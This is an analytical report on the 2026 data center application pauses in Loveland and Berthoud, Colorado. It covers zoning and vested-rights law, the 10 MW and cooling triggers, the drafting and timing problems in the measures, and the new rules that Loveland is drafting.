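# The data center pauses in Loveland and Berthoud, Colorado

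## Data centers, zoning and local pauses in Colorado

Loveland and Berthoud are neighboring Colorado communities roughly 45 miles north of Denver. In September 2026, Loveland stopped taking land-use applications for large data centers for up to 12 months, and Berthoud moved toward a one-year moratorium. A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Neither government has banned data centers, but each wanted time to write rules for them. They sought to pause applications first because Colorado law usually lets a developer hold a local government to the rules in force when the application was filed.

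Loveland, in Larimer County, had 76,378 people in the 2020 census. Berthoud, mostly in Larimer County with a part in Weld County, had 10,332. Loveland has a home-rule charter, a sort of local constitution that Colorado lets a city's voters adopt. Its elected mayor and council set policy, and a city manager runs the departments. Berthoud has an elected mayor and trustees and a town administrator.

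Loveland runs its own water and electric utilities and gets its wholesale power from Platte River Power Authority, which it owns together with Fort Collins, Longmont and Estes Park. The council that writes Loveland's zoning therefore also has a say in the terms on which a data center would get power and water. Unlike Loveland, Berthoud has no electric utility. Xcel Energy, an investor-owned company, and the Poudre Valley Rural Electric Association, a cooperative, supply the town and its surroundings. Berthoud does run a water system, and the Little Thompson Water District also serves customers in and around the town.

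### From a server room to a hyperscale campus

Data centers range from one room in a company's office to millions of square feet, according to *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development* (Wilson, 2026). They have kept websites online and processed card payments for decades. The newer work of training and running AI models takes more space and far more electricity.

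The smallest data centers are the server rooms of shops, clinics and city halls, which draw kilowatts of power. A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts. VandenEinde (2026) reported in November, in *Boulder County Commissioners ban large-scale data centers*, that Boulder County's new limit is 50 kilowatts, or 0.05 MW.

A colocation data center is a commercial building whose owner rents space and power to several customers. Most of Colorado's roughly 60 data centers are small to medium-sized colocation centers, according to an energy-efficiency advocate cited in *What's the status of massive data centers in Colorado?* (Booth, 2026). One of the more contested is the CoreSite project in north Denver. Its first phase uses about 18 MW, and the full three-phase site would use 65 to 75 MW.

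A hyperscale data center usually serves one technology company and often draws 100 MW or more. There is no agreed distinction between hyperscale and large colocation sites, and sources differ on how many hyperscale sites Colorado has. Wilson lists one, the QTS campus in Aurora. *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists none in operation and five proposed or under construction. Builders were still expanding the QTS campus in August 2026, so the two sources may be classifying it differently.

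Local governments mostly measure data centers in megawatts, which is more useful than floor area because the same room can hold lightly used storage or densely packed AI servers. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the power figure also gives a rough idea of how much cooling a building needs. Utilities also need enough wires and generation to meet its highest draw.

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate of electricity use, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) measures the amount used over time. A 10 MW data center running at full power uses 10 MWh in an hour, 240 MWh in a day and 87,600 MWh in a year. FAS equates 100 MW with the demand of more than 105,000 Colorado households. A full year at 100 MW comes to 876,000 MWh, or about 8.3 MWh per household, so FAS appears to assume that the data center runs at full power around the clock. A real one would use somewhat less.

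The first phase of the CoreSite data center project is 18 MW, and the whole plan is about four times that size. Anyone writing a rule with a megawatt threshold has to decide whether to count the first phase or the whole plan.

### Zoning and the date of the application

*County Land Use Overview* (2023), a guide from the association Colorado Counties, Inc. (CCI), describes the classic form of zoning, which sorts land uses by type (residential, commercial, industrial and so on) and gives each type its own districts. The code lists what an owner may do in each district. If it allows a use by right, staff approve the plans without a public hearing as long as they meet the written standards. A conditional use needs its own permit. The local government reviews the proposal in public and can refuse it or attach conditions, for example on noise or the placement of generators.

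Changing a use from by-right to conditional is a serious change even if the code bans nothing. Loudoun County, Virginia, is the largest data center market in the world. Virginia's courts do not let localities freeze applications, so the county ended by-right approval and made data centers a conditional use, according to Bommarito (2026) in *Moratorium Nation*, a survey of moratoria across the United States.

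Many codes do not assign data centers to a list. Commissioners in Jefferson County, west of Denver, noted in May that their zoning policy had no clear definition of a data center and that the closest definition was almost 50 years old, Wilson reports. Without a listing, planners have to match the application to the closest use in the code. If that use is a warehouse or an office, a building with the electrical demand of a small city could qualify for staff approval.

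The filing date matters because a local government must judge an application for a site-specific development plan only by the laws in effect when the applicant submitted it, under a section of the Colorado Code that dates from 1999 (§ 24-68-102.5 (2022)). The one exception is that a new rule can apply to a pending application when the immediate preservation of public health and safety requires it.

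A landowner gains stronger protection once the local government approves a site-specific plan after notice and a public hearing. C.R.S. Section 24-68-103 then gives the owner a vested property right to complete the project on the approved terms, and the right stays with the land if the owner sells. General building, fire and electrical codes still apply under C.R.S. Section 24-68-105. An older, judge-made rule, summarized in Levy's *Changes to Colorado's Vested Property Rights Law*, lets an owner who has taken substantial steps in reliance on a valid building permit finish the work despite a later change in the law.

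Zoning alone does not give a landowner a vested right to build. If the rules allow a data center by right in the spring but change by the fall, the owner can rely on the old rules only if someone filed an application before the change. Moratoriums therefore typically stop a government from accepting applications as well as approving them. Otherwise, developers could file under the old standards while the city drafted new ones.

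### The power to pause, and its limits

A Colorado town's authority to declare a year's moratorium comes from the Local Government Land Use Control Enabling Act of 1974, as the Colorado Supreme Court interpreted it in *Droste v. Board of County Commissioners of the County of Pitkin* (2007). No state statute expressly grants that power. Pitkin County, around Aspen, had stopped processing most land-use applications in two valleys while it prepared a master plan that the state required. The county expected to need 60 days but took about ten months. The Droste family, who owned about 925 acres there, sued. They argued that counties could impose a pause only under a separate statute, which lets county commissioners restrict building temporarily for up to six months.

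The court disagreed, reading the six-month statute as giving counties an extra power to adopt pauses without a public hearing. The 1974 act gives local governments broad authority to plan for and regulate land use. The majority held that this authority necessarily implies a power to suspend applications for a reasonable time, through a public hearing process, while a plan is being prepared. Otherwise, landowners would have a strong incentive to build before the plan was ready.

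Justice Eid dissented, joined by one colleague. The legislature had enacted the act and the six-month limit together in 1974, and she saw no sense in setting a limit while giving counties a way around it. She also objected that Pitkin County's ordinance had no end date, so only a lawsuit could establish how long was too long.

*Droste* probably covers a pause like Loveland's or Berthoud's. The six-month statute's terms cover county commissioners and unincorporated land, not cities and towns, and a one-year limit addresses the complaint about open-ended pauses. But the holding concerns a master plan that the state had ordered, and suspending applications while writing zoning standards for one kind of building goes slightly beyond those facts.

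State law can also override a local pause. Under Colorado's constitution, a home-rule city's ordinance prevails over a conflicting state statute in purely local matters, but not where the state also has an interest. In *City of Fort Collins v. Colorado Oil and Gas Association* (2016), the state supreme court struck down a five-year fracking moratorium approved by Fort Collins voters because it made Colorado's detailed statewide oil and gas program useless in the city for years. The justices called five years "different in kind" from a brief pause and gave no opinion on a materially shorter moratorium.

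That silence is weaker support for a one-year pause than it might seem, because in the same opinion the court relied on a New Jersey case in which state law defeated a one-year moratorium on converting rental apartments to condominiums. Length mattered, but so did the existence of a state program that the local rule obstructed. Colorado has no comparable program for data centers, and in late 2026 a challenger would struggle to name a state policy that the Loveland or Berthoud pause obstructs, though a new statute could change this.

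The third limit is that a regulation that goes too far can amount to a taking, for which the government owes the property owner compensation. Doering (2026) explains in *Constitutional limits on moratoria*, a column for the Colorado Municipal League, that courts weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable investment expectations and the character of the government's action. An owner's hope of getting a permit counts for little. Moratoria have no fixed maximum length. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a 32-month moratorium at Lake Tahoe in 2002 but suggested that any lasting more than a year may deserve special skepticism, a threshold that a twelve-month pause just reaches. Colorado's court of appeals found no taking in a ten-month pause in Central City.

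Doering adds that a council cannot suspend an ordinance by a less formal act. Zoning codes are ordinances, so a moratorium that suspends a zoning code may be void if the council passes it by simple motion or resolution.

Drafting is another weakness of moratoriums. Bommarito examined 348 moratorium texts, covering solar, wind and battery projects as well as data centers, and found that 59% did not define the use they were stopping. In July, a Woodland Park council member warned that a careless definition could keep a Walmart or a Safeway from having a server room.

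### Colorado in 2026

Local pauses became much more common in Colorado within a few months. At the end of April, *Colorado Moratoria* (2026), an inventory that accompanies Bommarito's survey, had only three entries for the state. Larimer County's moratorium was in force, Denver's was awaiting a vote, and Logan County had already replaced its moratorium with permanent rules. By November 30, at least 18 cities and towns had passed moratoriums, according to a Colorado Municipal League count in Focal News' *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026). That is about 7% of the 269 municipalities the league represents, and the count excludes counties. In an earlier list in the league's *Data Centers*, the moratoriums ranged from six months in Monument and Palmer Lake to five years in Lochbuie.

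Larimer County's pause did not apply in Loveland or Berthoud because county zoning stops at city and town limits, so each had to adopt its own.

Communities elsewhere in the country were also pausing data centers. KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026), published in October, included outright bans in its count. In April, Bommarito had found 222 moratoriums, including those on solar, wind and battery projects. The methods differ too much to calculate a growth rate, but the number is clearly rising. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Wilson that moratoriums discourage investment and that communities should negotiate reasonable rules with developers.

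Colorado's towns also acted because the legislature had not. Lawmakers considered two competing bills in 2026. House Bill 1030 would have exempted data center builders from sales and use tax for 20 to 30 years, which legislative staff estimated would cost the state's general fund at least $29 million a year, The Colorado Sun reported. In return, a company would have had to invest $250 million and pay at least 110% of the average local wage. Senate Bill 102 initially had no tax break. It would have required data centers with a peak demand above 30 MW to secure renewable power, and it was meant to keep the cost of serving them off other customers' electric bills.

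Both bills failed in the last days of the session. House Bill 1030 failed days before the competing Senate bill, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers kill bid to regulate data center industry* (2026). Senator Cathy Kipp of Fort Collins rewrote her bill to include a tax incentive, but it still lacked the votes. On May 11 she asked the committee to postpone it indefinitely, and the members agreed unanimously, according to KSUT's *Colorado lawmakers reject environmentalist-backed effort to regulate data centers* (2026). Denver's council passed its one-year moratorium a week later.

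Kipp's co-sponsor, Representative Kyle Brown, saw the local pauses as an argument for a minimum state standard. "Moratoriums only exist for a finite period of time," he told Wilson, and asked what would come afterward. Kipp and Brown plan another bill for 2027, and Representative Junie Joseph of Boulder is drafting a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale centers. Governor-elect Phil Weiser wants to sign a data center law early in his term. The session opens on January 11 and can last 120 days, so any bill would pass by mid-May. Loveland's suspension would still have months left at that point, unless the council lifts it early.

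## Loveland's suspension of large data center applications

In June 2026, a few weeks after both state bills failed, Loveland councilor Sarah Rothberg proposed a temporary moratorium on large-scale data centers. She emailed the proposal as a "Rule of Four" request, according to *Data Center Options To Be Considered By Loveland City Council*, radio station KFKA's summary of Loveland Reporter-Herald reporting. Roughly, the rule lets four council members put a subject on a future agenda and have staff prepare for it. The council has nine members, including the mayor, so four votes are not enough to adopt a measure.

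Loveland had no data center proposal before it, but by July a company called Spark AI Foundry had contacted city staff about turning the former Woodward plant on Wilson Avenue into an AI data center, according to local radio station KMAX 94.3, which cited BizWest and the Reporter-Herald. Woodward left the site in 2020, and developer Martin Lind now owns it through a company. Spark had not filed an application and was still looking for partners, though its website already described the property as "now being purpose-built for AI infrastructure." The site was one of three on Spark's list, with others in Kansas and Michigan, and the company wanted 17 more, according to KFKA's *Loveland Eyed For Data Center*. Spark's marketing is weak evidence that anything will be built, but the company had picked out a specific building in Loveland before the council met to discuss a pause.

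That meeting was a study session on September 1. Residents packed the chamber, holding "No Data Centers" signs, according to KFKA's *Loveland City Council Backs Pause On Large Data Centers*. Acting Deputy City Manager Julia Holland told them that no data center application was pending and that the city was under no nondisclosure agreement with a developer. Council members said they wanted to learn from other municipalities, and they backed a pause so that staff could draft regulations and study how data centers affect the environment and local resources. A council cannot take a binding vote at a study session, so the pause still needed formal action.

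Loveland's council approved the suspension on September 15. The city has posted recordings of both meetings on its data center page, according to The NoCo Herald's *Loveland Council to hold Dec. 8 study session on data center power* (2026). Berthoud's trustees approved their own pause 5–2 a week later, according to Heltzell's *Berthoud OKs 1-year pause on data-center applications* (2026).

### What the suspension covers

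The suspension applies to data centers that use either at least 10 MW of electricity or industrial-scale cooling infrastructure, according to The NoCo Herald's *Loveland pauses data center land-use applications at 10 megawatts and above* (2026). The NoCo Herald uses AI to write its articles from public records, in this case a city news release.

The 10 MW threshold is common. FAS uses it in its proposal for monitoring data centers, to avoid burdening smaller company data centers that do no AI work, and notes that Broomfield and South Dakota use it too. Broomfield's council adopted an 18-month moratorium in July on new data centers of 10 MW or more, according to Denver7's *Broomfield approves 18-month pause on data center development* (2026). The threshold is also close to the level at which Platte River, Loveland's power supplier, treats a customer as a large load.

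Ten megawatts is a large load for Loveland, though small compared with a hyperscale campus. It equals the demand of about 10,500 Colorado homes, according to FAS's household comparison. That is roughly a third of the homes in the city, assuming around 2.4 people per household.

A 10 MW threshold still needs a rule for measuring power use. FAS counts average consumption, while utilities have to plan for peak demand. A data center that averages 8 MW and peaks at 12 MW would fall below the threshold on the first measure and above it on the second. It also matters whether the figure covers the whole building or only the servers. If cooling and other equipment add 30%, a data center with 8 MW of servers draws 10.4 MW. "Using" 10 MW most naturally means the whole building's draw, but a developer close to the threshold would have good reason to argue for counting only the servers.

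Phasing raises a similar problem, because a developer could apply for 9 MW now and plan to add another 9 MW later. Broomfield's moratorium expressly covers expansions as well as new buildings, so it would at least apply to the second application. Loveland could get the same result by adding an expansion's megawatts to those already on the site.

Without the cooling trigger, a developer could design a 9.9 MW data center to stay under the power limit and file under the existing code, however much cooling equipment it needed. Cooling also causes several of the effects that neighbors notice. Staff told the planning commission in October that their concerns included noise, heat-related microclimates and closeness to homes, schools and environmentally sensitive areas, according to The NoCo Herald's *Loveland’s yearlong data-center moratorium began in October, staff says* (2026).

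"Industrial-scale" is less precise than a megawatt figure, however. A 5 MW colocation center has to remove about 5 MW of heat, which takes around 1,400 tons of cooling capacity, compared with three or four tons for a house. Most people would call that industrial. Read broadly, the second trigger could cover many of the mid-sized centers that the first seems to exempt. Staff evidently read it more narrowly, since they treat centers under 10 MW "without industrial cooling" as a real category.

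Newer equipment makes it even harder to define industrial-scale cooling. KMAX reported that Deep Green, one of Spark's partners, submerges servers in a biodegradable mineral oil and sends the captured heat to nearby facilities such as swimming pools. This method might use less water and make less noise than rooftop chillers. Whether it counts as industrial-scale depends on whether the city considers the amount of heat or the type of machinery.

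Loveland has stopped accepting, processing and approving land-use applications for projects that meet either trigger, according to The NoCo Herald's *Loveland staff propose public hearings for larger data centers* (2026). Because of Colorado's filing-date rule, nearly all of the suspension's effect comes from refusing new applications. The city had no pending applications to process or approve.

Smaller data centers without industrial-scale cooling can still apply, and the existing code allows them by right. The suspension concerns applications, so a company can presumably keep talking to staff, as Spark did, and prepare plans to file when the pause ends. Reusing an existing building, as Spark considered doing with an old plant, can need less land-use review than putting up a new one. If a conversion needed only building permits, a suspension of land-use applications might not stop it.

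Spark's Kansas project gives some idea of the scale the company has in mind. Data Center Map's *Spark AI Foundry Olathe*, a commercial directory entry, lists a first phase with about 21 MW of computing equipment and plans to expand to 500 MW. A first phase of that size in Loveland would be more than twice the limit, even without cooling. Spark plans to power the Kansas site with on-site fuel cells. Doing the same in Loveland should not avoid the suspension, which is based on how much electricity a data center uses, regardless of who supplies it.

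### When it ends

The suspension ends when the council adopts comprehensive regulations or 12 months after it took effect, whichever comes first. The council can also end it sooner.

Staff hope to have rules ready for adoption by late spring or early summer of 2027. If they meet that schedule, the new regulations would end the pause before the 12 months run out. The word "comprehensive" could cause a dispute if the council acts in stages. If it adopted zoning standards in June and left electric and water terms until the fall, a developer could argue that the suspension ended in June, and the city could answer that the rules were not yet comprehensive. The council could avoid this dispute by adopting all the rules together or by stating in the June ordinance whether the suspension continues.

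It is unclear when the 12-month suspension expires. The council acted on September 15, but staff told planning commissioners on October 12 that the 12 months had begun in October, and The NoCo Herald's account of the meeting gives no reason. The suspension would expire in mid-September 2027 if counted from the vote, or about two to four weeks later if counted from early October. The difference would matter if the new rules were not ready by then, because a developer who filed on the first day after the suspension ended could hold the city to the old code.

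The obvious explanation is a delayed effective date. Colorado's home-rule cities commonly pass an ordinance at two meetings and then wait some days before it takes effect, so an ordinance introduced on September 15 would take effect in October. Loveland's measure seems to have been a resolution, however, which a council can usually pass in one vote. Staff attached Resolution R-48-2026 to the packet for the October 27 study session on data centers, so it is very likely the measure that adopted the suspension. A resolution can also set a later starting date.

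The form matters because, as Doering pointed out for the Colorado Municipal League, a council may not be able to suspend an ordinance by resolution. Loveland's zoning rules are in its Unified Development Code, and the suspension stops the city from taking applications that the code would otherwise allow. If R-48-2026 is the only authority for the suspension, a developer whose application is refused could ask a court to declare the suspension void. The city would have a stronger case if a separate ordinance or the code itself authorized the pause.

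Nobody has had a reason to bring that case. The city still had no pending application for any type of data center on December 3, and the suspension remained in force. The council could remove the doubt by reenacting the pause as an ordinance while there is still no applicant to object.

### What residents and councilors wanted

The signs on September 1 called for no data centers, but speakers at later meetings mostly distinguished between them by size. A Ward 2 resident told the planning commission in October that many people wanted "some sort of ban, particularly in the larger size scale, the hyperscale size." The resident also asked the city to consider facilities of 10 MW or more and argued that Loveland's infrastructure is poorly suited to heavy activity.

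On October 27, a speaker for the Coalition for Sensible Data Center Regulation in Loveland told the council that data centers "must always require special user permits and public votes." Unlike the suspension, this requirement would also apply to small data centers that staff can approve today.

Three councilors could all support a year's pause but disagreed on what should follow it. One wanted more information before ruling out a colocation project that might benefit the city, while another favored banning hyperscale centers. The third opposed hyperscale centers and incentives for them. That member asked the city to consider fees, a tax that voters would have to approve, and whether the code could address colocation centers of up to 25 MW. Staff said in October that it was still unclear whether the council would add regulations, restrict certain sizes or prohibit data centers more broadly.

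That uncertainty is a large part of the burden on a developer. A company can design around a noise limit or a setback once it knows the requirement, but it is much harder to justify spending money on a site where the council might ban the project.

### Acting before anyone applied

Loveland had no application on file and no nondisclosure agreement, so the council could be accused of acting on a problem the city did not have. Developers often ask local officials to sign such agreements, which keep a company's name and plans private during negotiations. Holland's statement therefore meant that the city had not promised any developer secrecy.

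But her statement covered only the city's own position. The lack of an application was poor evidence that no company was interested, because a company can study a site, negotiate with its owner and look for tenants without asking the city to sign anything. Spark had advertised the Woodward site, and by July the press had reported its contact with city staff, but Loveland still had no application in September.

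The bigger weakness in the objection is that waiting for an application would limit the city's choices. Loveland's code, which the council adopted in late 2018, has no definition or standards specific to data centers and allows all types by right in six zones. If a developer applied to build a 50 MW project in one of those zones, staff would generally have to judge it by the existing code, even if the council changed that code the following week.

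Residents would also lose their chance to speak. The code requires no public outreach for a by-right data center, so neighbors might learn about one only after staff had approved it. If the council had waited for a real proposal to debate on its merits, it would not have had a vote under the existing code.

Loveland had another check on large projects because it owns the electric utility. A data center needs power, and connecting a large customer takes planning and money. This reduces the risk of waiting, but on-site generation could weaken the check. The directory entry describes the on-site fuel cells in Spark's Kansas plan as a way to bypass the queue for a grid connection. A developer who did the same in Loveland would depend much less on the city's utility, so zoning would matter more.

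The council could also have written new rules without stopping applications. Aurora's council first chose that course, voting 6 to 5 against a six-month moratorium, with the mayor breaking the tie, and directing work on development standards instead, Denver7 reported. But in November it adopted a moratorium that runs through September 2027, according to Harford's *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027* (2026). Aurora is only a loose comparison because it is a much bigger data center market than Loveland and already has the QTS campus. Still, developers have a financial incentive to file early if a city keeps accepting applications while it writes standards.

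Larimer County's commissioners had already adopted a moratorium on data centers in January, covering the land around Loveland. The county gives much the same reason as Loveland's staff, that the county code contains no definitions or regulations for data centers. The moratorium gave developers who wanted a site in the area more reason to look inside city limits, which made it riskier for Loveland to keep accepting applications under its old code.

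The best evidence for the other side is that nobody rushed to file. Rothberg made her request in June, and by September 1 at the latest any developer could see that a pause was coming. If the suspension took effect only in October, developers had another two to four weeks after the vote to apply. Spark had a site and a reason to hurry, yet the city reported no applications on October 22. The majority in *Droste* had worried that landowners would race to build ahead of new rules, but that did not happen in Loveland. A few months without an application is weak evidence, though, especially since Spark was still looking for partners and a better-funded company might have filed.

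Acting early also means that the 12 months may run while no developer is waiting. If the rules aren't finished by the fall of 2027, the council will have to extend the pause or let it lapse. The U.S. Supreme Court has suggested that courts may scrutinize pauses longer than a year more closely, and an extension would take Loveland's past that point. A city could instead wait for a serious inquiry before starting its pause, but only if it could pass one before the developer filed an application. Loveland took about three months to get from Rothberg's email to a vote.

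The pause probably did little harm by comparison. It delayed no applicant, smaller centers could still apply, and an owner who merely hopes for a permit has a weak claim to compensation. The owner of the Woodward site may have lost a possible tenant, or at least a year. The Data Center Coalition's complaint that moratoriums discourage investment may be right in Loveland's case, but any such effect is hard to measure because developers who avoid the city over the pause leave no record. Given the filing-date rule and a code that allowed data centers of any size by right, the case for acting before an application was considerably stronger than the case for waiting.

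## Berthoud's one-year moratorium

Berthoud's trustees approved a one-year moratorium by five votes to two on Tuesday, September 22, a week after Loveland's council voted. Heltzell reported the decision the next day in BizWest, a regional business publication. It is unclear whether the trustees needed to vote again before the pause could take effect, so its start and end dates remain uncertain as of December 6.

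It is also unclear which trustees voted no, what reasons each side gave, how the moratorium defines a data center, and whether it exempts small ones.

A size threshold would matter a great deal in a town as small as Berthoud. It has 11,684 residents, according to census figures on MyTown's web page *Berthoud, CO*. That is probably a little under 5,000 households. By the FAS comparison, 10 MW is the demand of about 10,500 households. If Berthoud copied Loveland's 10 MW threshold, a data center just below it could use about twice as much electricity as all the town's homes. Boulder County's 50-kilowatt limit equals the demand of about 50 homes, which is low enough that a large employer's server room might exceed it.

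### The natural medicine precedent

The trustees had used a moratorium before. In November 2024 they suspended applications for businesses dealing in "natural medicine," Colorado's legal term for psilocybin and psilocin, the psychoactive compounds in certain mushrooms. Colorado voters had approved regulated adult access to these compounds through Proposition 122. The Town of Berthoud's *Ordinance No. T349* covered businesses that cultivate, process or dispense the compounds, and healing centers, the state-licensed facilities where a facilitator supervises their use.

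The trustees introduced, read and adopted that ordinance on the same day, so a single vote can be enough to pass a moratorium in Berthoud. The September 22 vote may well have been final, but the trustees would have needed another vote if they had only directed staff to draft an ordinance or had chosen to hold two readings.

The 2024 ordinance stopped the submission, acceptance, processing and approval of applications. Loveland's suspension covers all but submission. The difference matters because Colorado's filing-date rule depends on when an applicant submits an application. A developer in Loveland could submit plans that the city declines to accept, then argue that the submission had already fixed which rules apply. A ban on submission makes that argument harder, though a court would still have to decide whether a town can avoid the state rule this way.

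The ordinance had no size threshold, exemption for small operators or hardship procedure. It could rely on state law for its definitions because Colorado licenses healing centers. The state has no such program for data centers, so the trustees would have to write their own definition or take one from another government. If they only replaced "natural medicine" with "data centers" in the old text, they would leave the use undefined, as most of the moratoriums Bommarito examined did.

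An ordinance was a sound choice. If Berthoud's trustees used one again in September, their moratorium avoids the doubt about Loveland's resolution.

The 2024 ordinance set the moratorium's end date in two ways that may conflict. One section ended the moratorium on May 13, 2025, unless the trustees ended it sooner or extended it by another ordinance. A later section had it run for six months from the ordinance's effective date, but didn't give that date. The two sections agree only if the ordinance took effect almost immediately. In the ordinance, Berthoud describes itself as having the powers of a statutory town, meaning one organized under general state law without its own charter. Ordinances in such towns ordinarily take effect 30 days after publication unless the board declares an emergency, and this one had no emergency clause. If the 30-day rule applied, the six months would have ended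 around the middle of June 2025.

The same drafting in a data center moratorium would make it unclear whether the moratorium was still in force between late September and late October 2027. It could also leave a gap at the start, when a developer might file after the vote but before the ordinance took effect. The 2024 recitals, the statements of fact and purpose that precede the rules, refer to applications made after the date of adoption, so the trustees evidently wanted that pause to start at once. They could have removed the doubt by putting a start date in the operative text.

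### Why the trustees paused in 2024

Most of the reasons in the 2024 recitals would also apply to data centers. Berthoud had no zoning regulations for healing centers, and the trustees wanted time to draft some and take public comment. They also wanted prospective owners to know the local rules before investing. A data center developer could benefit in the same way, since buying land is risky when the town may soon change what an owner can build there. But a developer whose project already qualifies under the old code would prefer the certainty of that code to waiting for new rules.

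In 2024, state agencies had just issued natural medicine regulations, so the trustees mainly had to review them and decide what to add. With data centers, the town would have to work out standards for noise, power and cooling with much less help from the state, which is a fair reason to take a year instead of six months.

State law also limited how the earlier pause could end. According to the recitals, a municipality may not prohibit a licensed facilitator from providing natural medicine services within its boundaries, so the trustees could regulate only the time, place and manner of the business. Data center developers have no comparable right under Colorado law, so the board could probably follow this moratorium with a ban. That makes the new pause a bigger risk for a developer than the old one was for a healing center, even apart from its length.

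Berthoud is a statutory town, so unlike Loveland it cannot rely on home rule to defend its ordinances against state law. If the legislature set statewide siting rules in 2027 that conflicted with Berthoud's moratorium or the standards that followed it, the town would have to follow the state rules.

### What the development code already controls

Berthoud's land-use rules are in Chapter 30 of its municipal code. It is unclear whether the chapter names data centers in any zoning district. If it does not, the town has the same difficulty as Jefferson County, though the general provisions still give the town some control over projects the code does not name.

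Berthoud's development code requires approval before any development and requires buildings and land to follow the rules of their zoning district. Changing a property's use, or intensifying that use, without following the code is a violation. These rules would apply to a conversion like the one Spark considered in Loveland, so an owner in Berthoud could not safely assume that turning an existing warehouse into a data center requires only building permits. The town also will not issue a building permit unless the plans conform to the code.

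A violation can bring a fine of up to $2,650, up to a year in jail, or both, and each day counts as a separate offense. A year of maximum daily fines comes to about $967,000, which a company building a large data center might be willing to pay. The town's power to stop construction, revoke permits or seek an injunction would be a stronger deterrent.

The comprehensive plan, which sets out the town's long-term vision for its land, provides another check. If a proposal doesn't match the designation on the plan's preferred land-use map, the town must amend the plan before it can approve any zoning or subdivision. A developer who wanted to build on land marked for homes would therefore need a plan amendment as well as a permit. This check might have no effect on land already marked for industry, where a data center developer would be most likely to look.

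The code also preserves the trustees' authority under other laws to guard against development that is "scattered or premature" or that requires excessive public spending. A data center that needed expensive new roads or water lines might fit that description. But the clause adds no new powers and contains no measurable standard, so a refusal based on it alone would be harder to defend than one based on a written limit for noise or water use.

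Under the code, a final subdivision plat is one of the site-specific plans that give an owner a vested right. An approved plat for an industrial subdivision might protect its lots and streets from later changes, but whether it also included a right to build a data center on one of the lots would depend on what the trustees had approved.

These provisions weaken the claim that Berthoud had no protection without a moratorium. They work best against a project in the wrong place, but much less well against a large data center on land where the code already allows something similar. Loveland's electric utility gives it a second check on large projects. Berthoud has no electric utility, so it has to rely more heavily on its zoning.

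### A new code during the pause

The town was already replacing Chapter 30 when the trustees voted for the moratorium. They set aside an hour of their October 20 study session for an introduction to the proposed amendments, according to the agenda posted by MyTown. The planning commission was scheduled to hold a public hearing on October 22 on repealing and replacing the whole chapter.

It is unclear whether the draft includes data center standards or whether the trustees gave staff a deadline for writing them. Including them in the new code would let the town define the use, assign it to districts and set its review procedure together. But the new code also covers everything from signs to parking, and a dispute over data centers could delay the rest. The trustees could instead adopt the code first and amend it to add the standards before the moratorium expires.

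That second approach carries a legal risk. Berthoud's existing code repeals any earlier ordinance, resolution or motion of the trustees to the extent it conflicts with the code. If the replacement code keeps that clause and allows data centers, or a broader use that could include them, a developer could argue that adopting it repealed the moratorium. The trustees might then unintentionally end the pause months early through a general cleanup of the code.

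The town could reasonably respond by citing another clause, which provides that when the code and another ordinance differ, the more restrictive one governs. A moratorium is more restrictive than a rule allowing the use. A court would have to reconcile the two clauses. The trustees can avoid the dispute by stating in the adopting ordinance that the moratorium remains in force.

### The land around the town

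Loveland's vote gave Berthoud a practical reason to act soon afterward. Larimer County's pause was already in force, so a developer who still wanted a site in the south of the county now had more reason to consider Berthoud.

The same reasoning is weaker on the town's eastern side. Weld County (2026) added data centers to its code in April on a 4–1 vote, so a developer can seek approval to build on unincorporated land there. Berthoud's development code applies only inside the town limits, although the town plans for land up to three miles beyond them. The moratorium may therefore move a project a few miles away, where its noise or traffic would still affect residents and the town would have no vote on the permit.

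A landowner outside the town limits could also ask Berthoud to annex the property, perhaps to get town water. A moratorium worded like the 2024 ordinance might not stop that request, because a petition for annexation is not an application to establish a business. The trustees could refuse, or agree to annex and negotiate limits on a data center before the land came under the town's zoning. They would have more bargaining power at that point than they usually have over an owner already inside the town.

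## The rules Loveland is drafting

Loveland's *Title 18 Unified Development Code* has defined "data center" since 2018 as a building or part of one "used by telecommunications carriers, internet access providers, or internet service providers" to house and secure servers and similar equipment. City staff were therefore wrong about definitions when they wrote that Loveland's codes have no definitions or regulations specific to data centers, a statement The NoCo Herald reported from the agenda for an October 27 study session on the subject.

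The definition depends on who uses the building. A colocation center with an internet provider among its tenants clearly fits, but a building where one company trains AI models might not. The definition also has no size limit, so a single room and a 100 MW campus count as the same use.

The city could try to argue that an AI data center falls outside the definition, which would make it an unlisted use. The code has separate standards for deciding which requirements apply to unlisted uses, and staff might then compare the center to heavy industry, which needs a public hearing. But staff have already told the council that the code allows all types of data centers by right, and a developer's lawyer would surely cite that statement.

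Staff counted six zones where that by-right approval applies, but it is unclear which six they meant. Zoneomics' *Loveland City Zoning Code*, a commercial copy of the code, lists four commercial and mixed-use zones (Downtown, Developing Business, Mixed-Use Activity Center and Employment Center) and one industrial zone (Developing Industrial). Even if staff counted all five, at least one more must be residential, parkland, rural land or a planned unit development (a site with its own negotiated rules), unless they counted an overlay zone. One of the two high-density residential zones is a real possibility, because the code already allows offices in both.

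The draft rules are stricter for other large buildings. Heavy industry is allowed only in the industrial zone, with a conditional-use permit. A heavy logistics center needs the same permit in either the industrial or the Employment Center zone. A distribution company could therefore face a hearing that a 50 MW data center next door would avoid.

The code makes adequate power, water and other public facilities a condition of development approval. Staff could therefore refuse or delay a by-right data center if the electric system lacked the capacity to serve it, but not because they thought the city should save capacity for something else.

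### The October 27 proposal

On October 12, staff told planning commissioners that they had not drafted any regulatory language. Two weeks later, they took an outline of a plan to the council. The rules for a data center or other facility would depend on its size and type. Large-load centers could go only in certain industrial zones, and a new category of industrial use would need a conditional-use permit. Data centers under 10 MW without industrial cooling would keep their by-right approval.

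A larger or industrially cooled project would first need a neighborhood meeting. The Planning Commission would then hold a hearing, and the council would make the final decision.

The council's vote would be new, because under the current code the Planning Commission itself approves conditional uses after a public hearing. Staff told commissioners that the longer process could also cover other conditional uses, which in Loveland include jails, homeless shelters, salvage yards and waste transfer stations. A change prompted by data centers could therefore give the council the final decision on homeless shelters, and that deserves its own debate. The council could avoid this by requiring the extra vote only for data centers.

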